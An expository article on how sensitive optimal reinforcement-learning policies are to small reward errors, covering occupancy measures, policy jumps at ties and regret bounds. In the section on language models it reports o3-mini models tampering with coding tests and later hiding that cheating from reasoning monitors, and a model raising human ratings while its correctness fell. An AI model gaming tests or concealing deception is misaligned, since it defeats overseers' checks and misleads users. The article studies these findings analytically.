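# Sensitivity of optimal reinforcement-learning policies to small errors in the reward function

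## Rewards, optimal policies and three meanings of "sensitive"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns how to act by collecting rewards. A designer first expresses the task as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation. Training or planning then searches for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that collects the most reward over time. If the numbers differ slightly from what the designer meant, because of rounding, a badly set weight or a missing term, the search still looks for the best policy under the numbers as written, which may not produce the behaviour the designer intended.

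The true reward expresses what the designer wants, while the proxy reward is the one the agent actually optimises. The general worry about proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) quotes its short form, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Mathematical work on reward errors tests this informal worry in a setting where the measure, the target and the damage are all defined exactly.

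### The decision problem

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a starting distribution μ over states, a reward R(s,a) for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. All the sets here are finite. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and a deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state. The return of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards it collects on average:

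J(π) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … ]

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Many papers let the reward depend on the next state as well. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that averaging over next states gives a reward R(s,a) with exactly the same returns, although the two are interchangeable only for one fixed set of transition probabilities. R(s,a) is therefore enough as long as those probabilities don't change.

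In a very small MDP, an agent chooses once between two endless loops. The left loop gives a reward of 1.00 per step and the right loop gives 0.99, starting with the step on which the agent chooses. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 10 and 9.9, so the optimal policy goes left.

Suppose the proxy reward is 0.006 too low on the left loop and 0.006 too high on the right. The proxy rewards are then 0.994 and 0.996, which give proxy returns of 9.94 and 9.96. The optimal policy for the proxy always goes right, and its true return is 9.9. An error of about 0.6 per cent in the reward has completely changed the optimal behaviour and reduced the true return by 0.1 out of 10.

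Most of the theory describes this kind of switch through the optimal Q-function. Q*(s,a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after, and it satisfies the equation

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q*(s′,a′)

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. Exactly one function solves the equation. To see why, feed two different candidate functions into the right-hand side: the largest difference between them shrinks at least by the factor γ, so two distinct solutions cannot coexist. At the fork Q* is 10 for left and 9.9 for right. Inside the left loop it is again 10, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

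An action is optimal in a state if it has the highest Q*-value there, and an optimal policy takes only optimal actions. Every such policy maximises the return. But a policy can also maximise the return without being optimal in this sense, as Skalse and Abate note, because it can choose a suboptimal action in a state it never reaches. If the right-hand loop had a second action that gave no reward, a policy that goes left could choose that action there without reducing its return.

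### Return as a dot product

A policy affects the return only through how often, and how soon, it takes each action in each state. The occupancy measure records precisely this. For a policy π it is the list of numbers

η(s,a) = Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

with the sum over all steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Substituting this into the definition of the return and swapping the order of the sums gives

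J(π) = Σ η(s,a) R(s,a) = η · R

which is the dot product of two vectors, one for the policy and one for the reward.

In the two-route example, let p be the probability of going left. The occupancy measure has four entries: p for choosing left at the fork, 1 − p for choosing right, 9p for the steps inside the left loop and 9(1 − p) for those inside the right loop, where 9 = 0.9 + 0.81 + …. Multiplying each entry by its reward and summing gives J = 10p + 9.9(1 − p) = 9.9 + 0.1p under the true reward, which increases with p. The same calculation under the proxy gives J = 9.96 − 0.02p, which decreases with p.

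The formula computes the return in two steps. The first maps the policy to its occupancy measure and does not involve the reward. The second is linear in the reward, and is the only step a reward error affects. If the proxy is R + e, the proxy return of a policy differs from its true return by exactly η · e, which is the error weighted by how often the policy encounters it.

Not every list of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. The visits have to balance: for each state s′,

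Σ η(s′,a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) η(s,a)

The left side adds up the discounted visits to s′ over all actions. The right side adds the chance of starting in s′ to the discounted arrivals from all states and actions. For the left loop, this gives 9p = 0.9 × (p + 9p). Conversely, every non-negative solution belongs to some policy, where π(a|s) is η(s,a) divided by the sum of η(s,a′) over all actions a′. If that sum is zero, the policy never visits the state and can choose any action there. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same method for problems that average costs over time instead of discounting them.

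These linear constraints define a polytope, the higher-dimensional version of a polygon. Karwowski and colleagues prove that it is the convex hull of the deterministic policies' occupancy measures, meaning that every occupancy measure is a weighted average of deterministic ones. They start with a policy that randomises and pick a deterministic policy that uses only actions the randomising policy also uses. They then subtract the largest multiple of the deterministic occupancy measure that leaves no entry negative. At least one entry becomes zero, so after rescaling, the remainder randomises over fewer actions. Repeating the step eventually leaves only deterministic policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) adds that the deterministic policies correspond exactly to the polytope's corners, and that each corner is the only optimum for some reward function. The correspondence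 also holds for tasks with a fixed number of steps, according to *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026).

Finding an optimal policy therefore means maximising a linear function over a polytope, which is a linear programming problem. The reward is a direction, and the best policy is the corner that lies furthest along it. Changing the reward turns the direction but leaves the polytope unchanged. The same corner usually remains optimal after a slight turn, but when two corners lie almost equally far along the direction, a very slight turn can change which one is optimal. In the two-route example, the polytope is a line segment with "always left" at one end and "always right" at the other. Realistic problems have far more corners. With two actions in each of fifty states, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, more than 10¹⁵, so many near-ties are possible.

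### Does the policy change, what does it cost, and does the ranking survive?

Calling a policy "sensitive to the reward" may mean any of three things: that the optimal policy changes, that this change greatly reduces the true return, or that the proxy reward ranks policies differently from the true reward anywhere in the ranking. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

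Whether the policy changes depends on the reward-policy map, the function from a reward to the optimal policy chosen for it. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that this map can jump even where the Q-function changes smoothly.

The resulting loss, called regret, is the true return of the truly optimal policy minus the true return of the policy that is optimal for the proxy. In the two-route example this is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. Whether 0.1 is a lot depends on what one compares it with. Expressing it as a percentage of the optimal return means little, because adding 99 to every reward would change the returns to 1,000 and 999.9, and the loss from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, without changing the choice between the routes.

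A common remedy is normalised regret, which divides the regret by the difference in true return between the best policy and the worst. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses this measure, which doesn't change when a constant is added to the reward or the reward is multiplied by a positive number. Here it gives 0.1/0.1 = 1, the highest value possible, because the agent has taken the worse of only two loops. However, normalised regret is less informative when the worst policy has little relevance to the agent's mistake. If a third loop with zero reward is added, the range grows to 10 and the normalised regret falls to 0.01, although the agent makes the same mistake and loses the same amount of return.

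Variants of the example show how the answers come apart. Each list gives what the available loops pay per step.

| True reward | Proxy reward | Optimal policy | Regret | Normalised regret | Ranking of policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 0.99 | 0.994, 0.996 | switches | 0.1 | 1 | reverses |
| 1.00, 0.99, 0 | 0.994, 0.996, 0 | switches | 0.1 | 0.01 | changes in part |
| 1.00, 0.50, 0.49 | 1.00, 0.494, 0.496 | stays | 0 | 0 | changes in part |
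| 1.00, 1.00 | 1.001, 1.00 | narrows to one route | 0 | undefined | a tie breaks |
| 1.00, 0.99 | 2.00, 1.98 | stays | 0 | 0 | stays |

When both loops have a true reward of 1.00, every policy is optimal, but a proxy error of 0.001 makes only one of them optimal under the proxy. The set of optimal policies changes greatly, yet following the proxy loses no true reward. When the error swaps the order of two poor routes and doesn't affect the best one, the ranking changes but the optimal policy stays the same.

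Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat "same optimal policies" and "same ordering of policies" as two separate standards for calling rewards equivalent. Rewards that order policies the same way also have the same optimal policies, but the reverse need not hold. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, showed that a change of reward preserves the optimal policies as long as the same actions remain optimal in every state, however much it alters the values otherwise. Far fewer changes preserve the whole ordering, the simplest being to multiply all rewards by a positive constant.

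The ranking of policies matters even when two rewards share the same best policy, because training often stops before reaching that policy, and on the way there it moves towards whatever the proxy ranks higher. For this reason, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

Their example is a robot that can clean any of three rooms. The true rewards are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, and the proxy gives 1 for each. Cleaning all three rooms is optimal under both rewards, so the regret is zero. But the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) above cleaning only the kitchen (1), although their true rewards are 2.5 and 3. A robot with time for only some of the rooms could therefore choose the worse option. If the kitchen's true reward were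 2, the proxy would not reverse the order of any two sets of rooms.

The ranking standard is strict. The same paper proves that, when the agent may randomise freely, a proxy that reverses no pair of policies must rank all of them exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Almost any error in the reward therefore reverses some pair, so knowing that a proxy is hackable gives little indication of how much true return could be lost by optimising it.

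When the set of policies is finite, a proxy that distinguishes between some of them can generally differ from the true ranking without reversing any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem by adding an exception: if all the occupancy measures lie on one line, such a proxy must either agree with the true ranking completely or reverse some pair. The two-route example falls under this exception. With only two routes, any change in the ranking also changes the optimal policy, and there must be at least three options for the ranking to change while the optimal policy stays the same.

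### What "small" has to mean

The most direct measure of a reward error is the uniform error, the largest difference between proxy and true reward over all state-action pairs. The average error is the mean difference under a stated distribution of those pairs. In the two-route example, both equal 0.006 because the proxy is off by 0.006 everywhere.

Neither number indicates the direction of the errors. Raising both loops by 0.006, to 1.006 and 0.996, gives the same uniform error as before but does not affect the policy, the regret or the ranking. The earlier errors caused damage because they had opposite signs on two options that were already close.

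Two rewards with small values can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders. If R is the true reward, the loops give rewards of 0.001 and 0.00099 under 0.001·R, and −0.001 and −0.00099 under −0.001·R. No entry differs by more than 0.002, a third of the error that caused the switch earlier, yet the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves in general that the optimal policies for a reward are the worst ones for its negative. Skalse and colleagues use the example in the STARC paper to show that plain numerical distance is a poor guide, since replacing 0.001 with a smaller factor brings the two rewards as close together as one likes while their rankings stay opposite. Rewards can also be far apart and rank every policy identically, as R and 1,000·R do even though they differ by 999 on the left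 loop.

Dist measures designed for reward functions correct for scale before comparing them. Even without such a measure, we can compare the error with the difference in reward between the loops. Scaling the rewards by 0.001 shrinks that difference to 0.00001 per step, and an error of 0.002 is two hundred times as large. In the original example, the difference is 0.01 per step, and errors of 0.006 in opposite directions add up to 0.012, just enough to reverse which loop is better.

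## Why a tiny change in reward can switch the optimal policy

At the fork, an error of 0.006 changed every number in the problem only slightly but reversed the choice of route. Xu explains this in *The Policy Cliff* by splitting the reward-policy map into steps. The reward determines the optimal Q-function, which determines the optimal actions in each state, and a selection rule picks a policy from those actions. The Q-values change continuously with the reward, so the policy can jump only at the step where the agent picks the action with the largest Q-value.

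### Q-values change smoothly

Suppose two reward functions differ by at most δ in any state-action pair. Their optimal Q-functions, Q₁ and Q₂, then satisfy

max |Q₁(s,a) − Q₂(s,a)| ≤ δ/(1 − γ)

This is a standard result in dynamic programming. Let D be the largest difference between Q₁ and Q₂ over all state-action pairs. Each Q-value is an immediate reward plus γ times the average best Q-value in the next state. The immediate rewards differ by at most δ. The best next values differ by at most D, because changing each entry in a list by at most D changes the maximum by at most D. Every difference between Q₁ and Q₂ is therefore at most δ + γD. Since D is one of these differences, D ≤ δ + γD, and so D ≤ δ/(1 − γ).

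With γ = 0.9, the multiplier 1/(1 − γ) is 10, so an error of 0.006 can move the Q-values at the fork by at most 0.06, and both moved by exactly that much. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 100, because an error that recurs at every step adds up over many more steps. Mathematicians call a map with such a fixed multiplier Lipschitz continuous.

### Optimal actions can drop out, but clearly bad ones cannot enter

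The smoothness fails between the Q-values and the set of optimal actions, and it fails in one direction only.

A small enough change in reward cannot make a clearly bad action optimal. If an action's Q-value is 0.5 below the best and no Q-value moves by more than 0.06, the difference shrinks by at most 0.12 and the action stays suboptimal. With finitely many actions, a small enough error leaves every suboptimal action suboptimal.

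However, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make an optimal action suboptimal. When both loops give a reward of 1.00 per step, raising the left loop's reward by a millionth makes left the only optimal action.

These two properties are called upper and lower hemicontinuity. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines them for general spaces, but the definitions are simpler for a finite set of actions. Upper hemicontinuity means that any small enough change in the reward adds no actions to the optimal set, and lower hemicontinuity means that it removes none. The optimal set always has the first property but generally lacks the second when actions are tied.

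Xu also proves upper hemicontinuity for infinite action sets, such as all the angles of a steering wheel, provided the set is compact (roughly, bounded and including its endpoints). If a sequence of rewards approaches R, and optimal actions for those rewards approach some action a, then a is optimal for R. Each optimal action has a Q-value at least as high as any other action's under the same reward. Because the Q-values converge, this inequality still holds in the limit.

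The result is an application of Berge's maximum theorem. Under the theorem's continuity conditions, the best achievable value changes continuously even where the best choice changes abruptly. When the left loop's reward rises from 1.00 to 1.001, the optimal return rises only from 10 to 10.01, but only one of the two previously optimal actions is still optimal.

### Where the policy stays the same

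Xu shows that the reward-policy map is continuous in a neighbourhood of rewards if every state has a unique optimal action for every reward in that neighbourhood. When actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, a slight change in reward may shift the optimal action by a fraction of a degree. When there are finitely many actions, such as left and right at a fork, a deterministic policy cannot change gradually, so continuity means that a small enough change in reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

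In a finite MDP, if the optimal policy is unique at one reward function, it stays optimal under small enough changes to that reward. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026), which deals with decision problems that change over time, proves that this holds when each state has one optimal action with a positive lead over the others. The robustness radius is the size of the neighbourhood in which the policy remains optimal. According to *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a small change in the optimal Q-function can alter the optimal action only in states with a small action gap, so a policy covering a thousand states might be fragile in only three of them.

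Each corner of the polytope represents a policy, and that policy's region of optimality is the set of rewards for which the corner is optimal. The optimal policy changes only at the border of a region, where at least two corners tie for optimal.

*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024) gives a simple example. An agent moves left, right, up or down on a grid and receives a reward of c·x, where x is its horizontal position. If c is positive the agent should go right, and if c is negative it should go left. Changing c from 0.001 to −0.001 therefore reverses the optimal policy, even though the larger change from 2 to 1.9 has no effect on it. At c = 0 the reward is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal.

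Ingebrand and colleagues describe the general relationship between the reward function and the optimal policy as piecewise continuous with "sparse discontinuities". They train a single policy that takes a description of the reward as an extra input and must handle rewards that were not used in training. Their method depends on jumps being sparse because it works best if similar rewards usually call for similar behaviour. They concede that one could contrive a problem where jumps are not sparse, but say they don't observe this in practice. This is their impression from their own test environments, where they did not count how often jumps occur.

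### How to build a jump at a tie

Suppose that actions a₁ and a₂ tie for best in state s₀ under a reward R₀, and that the selection rule picks a₁. Xu constructs rewards arbitrarily close to R₀ for which a₂ is strictly better. Xu starts from the desired Q-function and works backwards to the reward. This is easier than starting from the reward, because changing the reward in one place also affects the Q-values of every state from which the agent can get there.

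Let Q₀ be the optimal Q-function for R₀. Define Q_ε as the same function with a small amount ε added to the Q-value of a₂ in s₀. The equation for the optimal Q-function, known as the Bellman equation, can then be rearranged to give a reward:

R_ε(s,a) = Q_ε(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q_ε(s′,a′)

Only one function solves the Bellman equation for a given reward, so Q_ε must be the optimal Q-function for R_ε. The Q-value on the right-hand side changes by at most ε and the discounted future value by at most γε, so R_ε differs from R₀ by at most ε(1 + γ) in any state-action pair. Under R_ε, the Q-value of a₂ is exactly ε higher than that of a₁. This holds for every positive ε, so the optimal policy switches no matter how close R_ε is to R₀.

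In the version of the two-route problem where both loops give a reward of 1.00, all the Q-values are 10. If we raise the Q-value of turning right at the fork by ε = 0.01, to 10.01, the formula gives a reward of 10.01 − 0.9 × 10 = 1.01 for turning right, and every other reward stays at 1.00. If we also add a road that leads to the fork, its reward must fall by 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 to keep its Q-value the same, because the fork's value has risen by 0.01. The two adjustments have opposite signs, so no reward moves by more than ε, and the bound of ε(1 + γ) is slightly looser than necessary.

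Changing the tie-breaking rule doesn't remove the jump, because a small change in reward can still favour the action the rule didn't select. For example, if the rule selects left at a tie, the policy switches to right when a small change favours right.

Nor does it help to choose at random. If m actions tie and the policy gives each a probability of 1/m, a tiny change in favour of one action raises its probability to 1 and lowers the others to 0. The usual measure of such a shift is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The favoured action contributes 1 − 1/m to the sum, and the other m − 1 actions contribute 1/m each, so the distance is

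½ × [(m − 1)/m + (m − 1)/m] = (m − 1)/m

This is 0.5 for two tied actions and 0.9 for ten. It does not shrink as ε goes to zero.

Ties like these are common in gridworlds, where going up first and going right first can be equally good ways to reach a target. *Optimal Navigation in Stochastic and Disordered Gridworlds* (2026) also gives tied actions equal probability, and calculates how likely irregularities in the environment are to change the optimal action. At large forces, this probability is highest along the horizontal and vertical lines through the target, where the regular environment has only one optimal action. A unique optimal action stays optimal under small enough disturbances, but a disturbance of a given size may still be large enough to change it.

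### Does the jump matter?

Exact ties between optimal actions are rare among random rewards, which is a reason to doubt that they matter. Suppose all the rewards in a finite MDP are fixed except the one for a particular action a in a particular state s. Then a is the best action in s if its reward is above some threshold, another action is best if it is below, and there is a tie only at the threshold. A reward drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of equaling that threshold.

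Switching actions at a tie loses no return, since both actions are worth the same under R₀. Close to a tie the loss is small, since the return lost to a uniform error is at most proportional to the size of that error. In the c·x example, suppose x runs from −5 to 5 and c is 0.001. An agent that goes left by mistake gets −0.005 per step instead of 0.005. The "cliff" in the paper's title refers to an abrupt change in behaviour, not in the return measured by the same reward.

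This protection does not extend to errors about how the environment works. In another example by Ingebrand and colleagues, an agent can collect a reward of 10 in an upper room, but only if it moves faster than a treadmill on the way there. Otherwise, its best option is a reward of 1 in a lower room. If the treadmill is slightly faster than the designer believes, the agent heads for the upper room even though its chance of getting through has dropped from 1 to 0. It can then lose all the reward it would have earned in the lower room.

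Real reward errors are not infinitely small, so they can change the optimal action when two actions are nearly tied as well as when they are exactly tied, and near-ties are common in large problems. If the Q-values of n actions were independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best and the second best would be 1/(n + 1), which is 0.2 for four actions and 0.01 for 99. Across a thousand states with 99 actions each, the smallest gap would average about 0.00001. Real Q-values are not independent, but the more choices there are, the more likely it is that two of them are almost equally good.

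Many rewards that people write are round numbers, and many are just 0 or 1, rather than random values. Xu argues that pass-or-fail rewards produce a huge number of ties, because every way of reaching the correct answer earns the same reward. This is strictly true only if late rewards count as much as early ones. With a discount factor γ below 1, a correct answer after 200 steps is worth less than one after 100, so only correct answers of equal length tie. With γ = 1, all correct answers tie, but the bound δ/(1 − γ) becomes infinite. For a task of at most T steps, the bound Tδ can replace it.

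Two policies that tie under the proxy may also differ greatly under the true reward. Suppose both loops give a proxy reward of 1.00 per step, but on every step of the right-hand route the agent does damage that the designer would count as a loss of 0.80. The true returns are 10 for left and 2 for right. Raising the proxy reward for the left loop by 0.001 makes the optimal policy go left, which loses nothing. Raising it for the right loop instead makes the policy go right, which loses 8. These two proxies are only 0.001 apart, but both were already wrong by about 0.8 per step on the right-hand route, and the tiny change only determines whether the agent takes that route.

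The number of actions that change is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. At the fork, the policy changes in one state, and the agent then spends every later step in a different loop. A language model that starts its answer with a different word may go on to write a completely different answer. Tests of the old behaviour may therefore no longer apply after a slight adjustment to the reward. Xu makes a similar point by noting that moves in Go matter only because they win the game, whereas a language model's output is itself the product.

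### What the theory explains about language models

To apply the theory to language models, Xu treats the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action. The earlier theorems apply because the vocabulary is finite and the text and chosen token together determine the next state.

One result concerns incomplete rewards, in which the true reward is the training reward plus a missing part. Suppose the trained policy reaches a state where another action is also optimal under the training reward but does better on the missing part than the policy does. Switching to that action would increase the total, so the policy is not optimal for the true reward. For example, a model may give the right answer but ignore the requested format, or guess the answer and then invent a justification. This is a different problem from sensitivity to small errors, because the missing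 part may be large and the argument doesn't involve a jump in the optimal policy.

The tie construction applies more directly when developers deliberately add a small extra reward. If a model can answer correctly in either free text or a structured format, a small bonus for the structured format makes it the only optimal choice. A length penalty can do the same for short answers. Xu's example is a reward by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck, which gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for each token by which the answer misses a target length. Missing by 100 tokens lowers the reward by only 0.03, which can decide between two correct answers. But missing by 1,000 tokens lowers it by 0.3, and beyond about 3,300 tokens the penalty outweighs the reward for being correct, so the penalty acts as a tie-breaker only for modest differences in length. Their models learned to follow the targets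 and answered more questions correctly than a baseline with a hard limit on tokens.

Most of Xu's evidence comes from reinterpreting other people's experiments. In one, OpenAI trained o3-mini models on coding tasks with a grader that checked only whether tests passed. The models learned to tamper with the tests, and the rate of attempted cheating reached nearly 80 per cent. In a follow-up, researchers penalised models whose written reasoning revealed cheating. The models then solved more tasks honestly, but when they cheated, their reasoning almost never revealed it. Xu interprets this as a jump from open to hidden deception, but acknowledges that the size of the change in reward is unknown and may have been significant.

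Tingchen Fu and colleagues trained four versions of the Qwen2.5 language model to reason better, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter general model improved from 13.59 to 28.39 per cent correct on five mathematics benchmarks, while the share of its responses that met every user constraint fell from 15.95 to 10.48 per cent. In the other three models, that share fell by less than two percentage points. These results fit well with the idea of an incomplete reward, but such small declines are weak evidence that a tiny change in reward can abruptly switch the optimal policy.

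In a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, training on human feedback raised people's ratings of a model's answers by 9.4 points while a measure of true correctness fell by 1.8. The reward was wrong in a way the model could exploit, but nobody showed that the error was small or that the original policy was nearly tied with another. In experiments by Yiqing Liang and colleagues, changing the mixture of training data had large effects on performance. Xu considers these results suggestive but not strict proof.

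Xu's own experiment comes closer to a direct test. It starts from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model for text and images. Training used three kinds of prompt (safety, human values and general), each with its own reward model, and sampled eight responses per prompt. Model-1 and Model-2 were trained on the same data in the same proportions and differed only in a slight change to the safety reward model. Model-3 used the same reward models as Model-1, but its training data omitted about 200 prompts that human annotators found hard to classify as unsafe or normal.

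Compared with Model-1, Model-2 showed what Xu calls "significant and widespread performance shifts" on safety and human-value benchmarks that differed from the training data. Removing the 200 prompts also made a large difference. But Xu does not say how much the modified reward model changed the rewards, so we can't compare the size of that change with the size of the performance shifts. Xu also does not mention repeating the runs with different random seeds. Training runs with identical rewards can produce different policies, so without repeats it is hard to know how much of the difference came from the reward.

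The comparison with Model-3 is even less direct, because the reward models did not change. In Xu's theory, a model trained on several rewards behaves as if it were optimising a weighted average of them, with weights that depend on the state. This averaging cannot amplify a small error in one reward model, but the error can still break a tie in the averaged reward. Xu suggests that removing the ambiguous prompts changed how the model weighed its rewards, but the theorems assume the weights stay fixed. The training also included a small penalty for departing from the starting model. With a penalty like that, or an entropy bonus for keeping the policy random, the optimal policy changes rapidly but continuously with the reward instead of jumping.

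These theorems all concern exactly optimal policies, which training a large model rarely produces. A model that stops training early may respond gradually to a change in reward even where the optimal policy jumps. Xu notes that training algorithms also add noise, because each update relies on a limited sample of data. This noise may push a model from one near-optimal behaviour to another even when the reward stays the same. Xu names the lack of systematic empirical validation as one of the paper's limitations. Xu's laboratory still lists the paper as a preprint, and no independent replication or direct reply seems to have appeared in 2026.

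## How much return a uniformly small error can cost

When an error in the reward changes the optimal policy, the new policy may earn much less true return or just as much. If the proxy reward is within ε of the true reward for every action in every state, the loss is bounded, and a few lines of algebra give the bound.

Xu starts from the smoothness of the Q-values, which relates the best return under one reward to the best return under another. This is not quite enough, because regret compares the truly optimal policy with the proxy's optimal policy under the true reward. The derivation therefore also has to account for how well the proxy's optimal policy does under that reward.

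### Splitting the regret

Let π* be the optimal policy for the true reward and π̂ the optimal policy for the proxy. Write J for the true return of a policy and Ĵ for its proxy return. Adding and subtracting Ĵ(π*) and Ĵ(π̂) splits the regret into three brackets:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The left bracket is the amount by which the proxy undervalues the truly optimal policy. The middle bracket compares the two policies under the proxy and cannot be positive, because π̂ maximizes the proxy return. The right bracket is the amount by which the proxy overvalues π̂.

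The outer brackets each compare two rewards on a single policy, so each is a dot product of the reward errors with that policy's occupancy measure. The entries of an occupancy measure always add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), because the agent takes exactly one action at every step. If no error is larger than ε, neither outer bracket can exceed ε/(1 − γ), and so

regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

In the two-route example, the brackets are 10 − 9.94 = 0.06, 9.94 − 9.96 = −0.02 and 9.96 − 9.9 = 0.06, which add up to the regret of 0.1. The bound is 2 × 0.006/0.1 = 0.12. It exceeds the regret by 0.02, the right-hand route's lead under the proxy.

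Some problems have no discount factor and score a policy by its average reward per step. The share of time the agent spends on each state-action pair then replaces the occupancy measure. These shares add up to 1, so the regret is at most 2ε per step. Eric Langlois derives this bound in a blog post, *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, in reply to the idea that any error in a reward function must lead to bad results. In the two-route example, the agent loses 0.01 per step and the bound is 0.012. For a task of at most T steps scored by its total reward, the same argument shows that the regret is at most 2Tε.

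If training or planning produces a π̂ whose proxy return is up to δ below the maximum, the middle bracket can be as large as δ, and the bound becomes 2ε/(1 − γ) + δ. The lecture notes *Certainty Equivalence* similarly split a learned policy's error into an optimisation error (here δ) and an estimation error (here the 2ε/(1 − γ) term).

The δ in this formula is a shortfall in total return, so it counts only once. *Upper bounds on policy loss*, another set of lecture notes, covers a planner that may choose a slightly suboptimal action at every step. The shortfalls from each step add up as reward errors do. With γ = 0.9, a planner that gives up 0.01 at each decision can lose 0.1 in total.

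### The bound is tight, but only in the worst case

No multiple of ε smaller than 2ε/(1 − γ) bounds the loss in every case. Suppose the proxy is 0.0051 too low on the left loop and 0.0051 too high on the right. The proxy rewards are then 0.9949 and 0.9951, so the agent goes right and loses 0.1, while the bound is 0.102. As the error shrinks toward 0.005, the agent still loses 0.1 and the bound approaches 0.1.

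The largest possible regret shrinks to zero as the error does. Near the true reward, a small change in the proxy can therefore switch the optimal policy abruptly, but it can change the true return only slightly. In the example of unnoticed damage, a change of 0.001 in the proxy lowered the true return by 8, but neither proxy was near the true reward. For an error of 0.8 per step, the bound allows a loss of up to 16.

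The bound is looser for most proxies than it is here, because regret reaches it only if the errors have opposite signs in the right places. An error that is the same everywhere causes no regret, so a tighter bound depends on the spread of the errors. If every error lies between a and b, the regret is at most (b − a)/(1 − γ), which equals the earlier bound only when the errors reach both −ε and ε.

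The bound can be useless for a good proxy that differs from the true reward only in scale. If the proxy doubles both rewards in the two-route example, the uniform error is 1.00 and the bound is 20, although the agent loses no return. Halving the proxy removes the error. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, similarly rescale and shift the costs to obtain bounds that may be tighter.

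### Which direction of error does harm

The uniform bound treats an error in one state like an error of the same size in any other. The outer brackets are more selective. Written out with the occupancy measures η* of π* and η̂ of π̂, and with R̂ for the proxy reward, they give

regret ≤ η* · (R − R̂) + η̂ · (R̂ − R)

A proxy can therefore cause a loss only by being too low where the truly optimal policy goes, or too high where the chosen policy goes. The formula does not include errors of any size in places that neither policy visits. It also sums errors over all of a policy's visits, so a reward that is too low in one state can cancel one that is too high in another.

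For the agent that does unnoticed damage, the one-sided bound estimates the lost return much better than the uniform error does. The proxy that sends the agent right gives the correct reward on the left loop and a reward 0.801 too high on the right loop, so the one-sided bound is 8.01. The agent's actual loss of return is 8.

Langlois concludes that a designer who lacks information should guess rewards too low rather than too high. A low guess does no harm in states that the best policy avoids anyway, whereas optimisation steers the agent towards states where the proxy reward is too high. But the designer usually doesn't know which states the best policy visits, and too low a reward in those states can also cause a loss. The chosen policy is easier to check, because the designer can watch what it does.

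The derivation does not assume that π* is optimal, so π* can be replaced by any policy, such as a human expert's. If the proxy does not undervalue the expert's behaviour or overvalue the agent's, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

Langlois sketches a learning procedure on this basis:

1. Collect human demonstrations, labelled with their true rewards, and fit a proxy that does not underestimate them.
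2. Find the optimal policy for that proxy and record what it does.
3. Lower the proxy reward for the recorded behaviour, without underestimating the human demonstrations, and add some new demonstrations.
4. Return to step 2.

Langlois calls this proposal very flawed and offers it only to illustrate how to use the bounds. One flaw is that step 3 lowers the reward for any method nobody has labelled, even if the agent discovers one better than anything the humans do. The procedure protects against doing worse than the humans largely by discouraging the agent from doing anything they did not do.

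### An error of 10 that costs nothing

In Langlois's main example, an agent moves along the real line and receives a true reward of 1 at the point s = 1 and nothing elsewhere. One proxy puts the reward in slightly the wrong place, while the other puts it in the right place but gets several of the amounts wrong.

| Point | True reward | Misplaced proxy | Uneven proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.999 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
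| s = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.999 |
| s = 2 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The misplaced proxy has a uniform error of 1, the full size of the reward, even though its target is only 0.001 away from the true one. The agent stops at 0.999 and gets no true reward.

The uneven proxy has a uniform error of 10, which gives a useless bound of 20 per step. Yet an agent that starts at 0 goes to s = 1 and stays there, which is optimal. The proxy is 0.001 too low there, but the optimal and chosen policies both go to that state, so the error cancels. The error of 10 at s = 2 doesn't matter because neither policy reaches that state.

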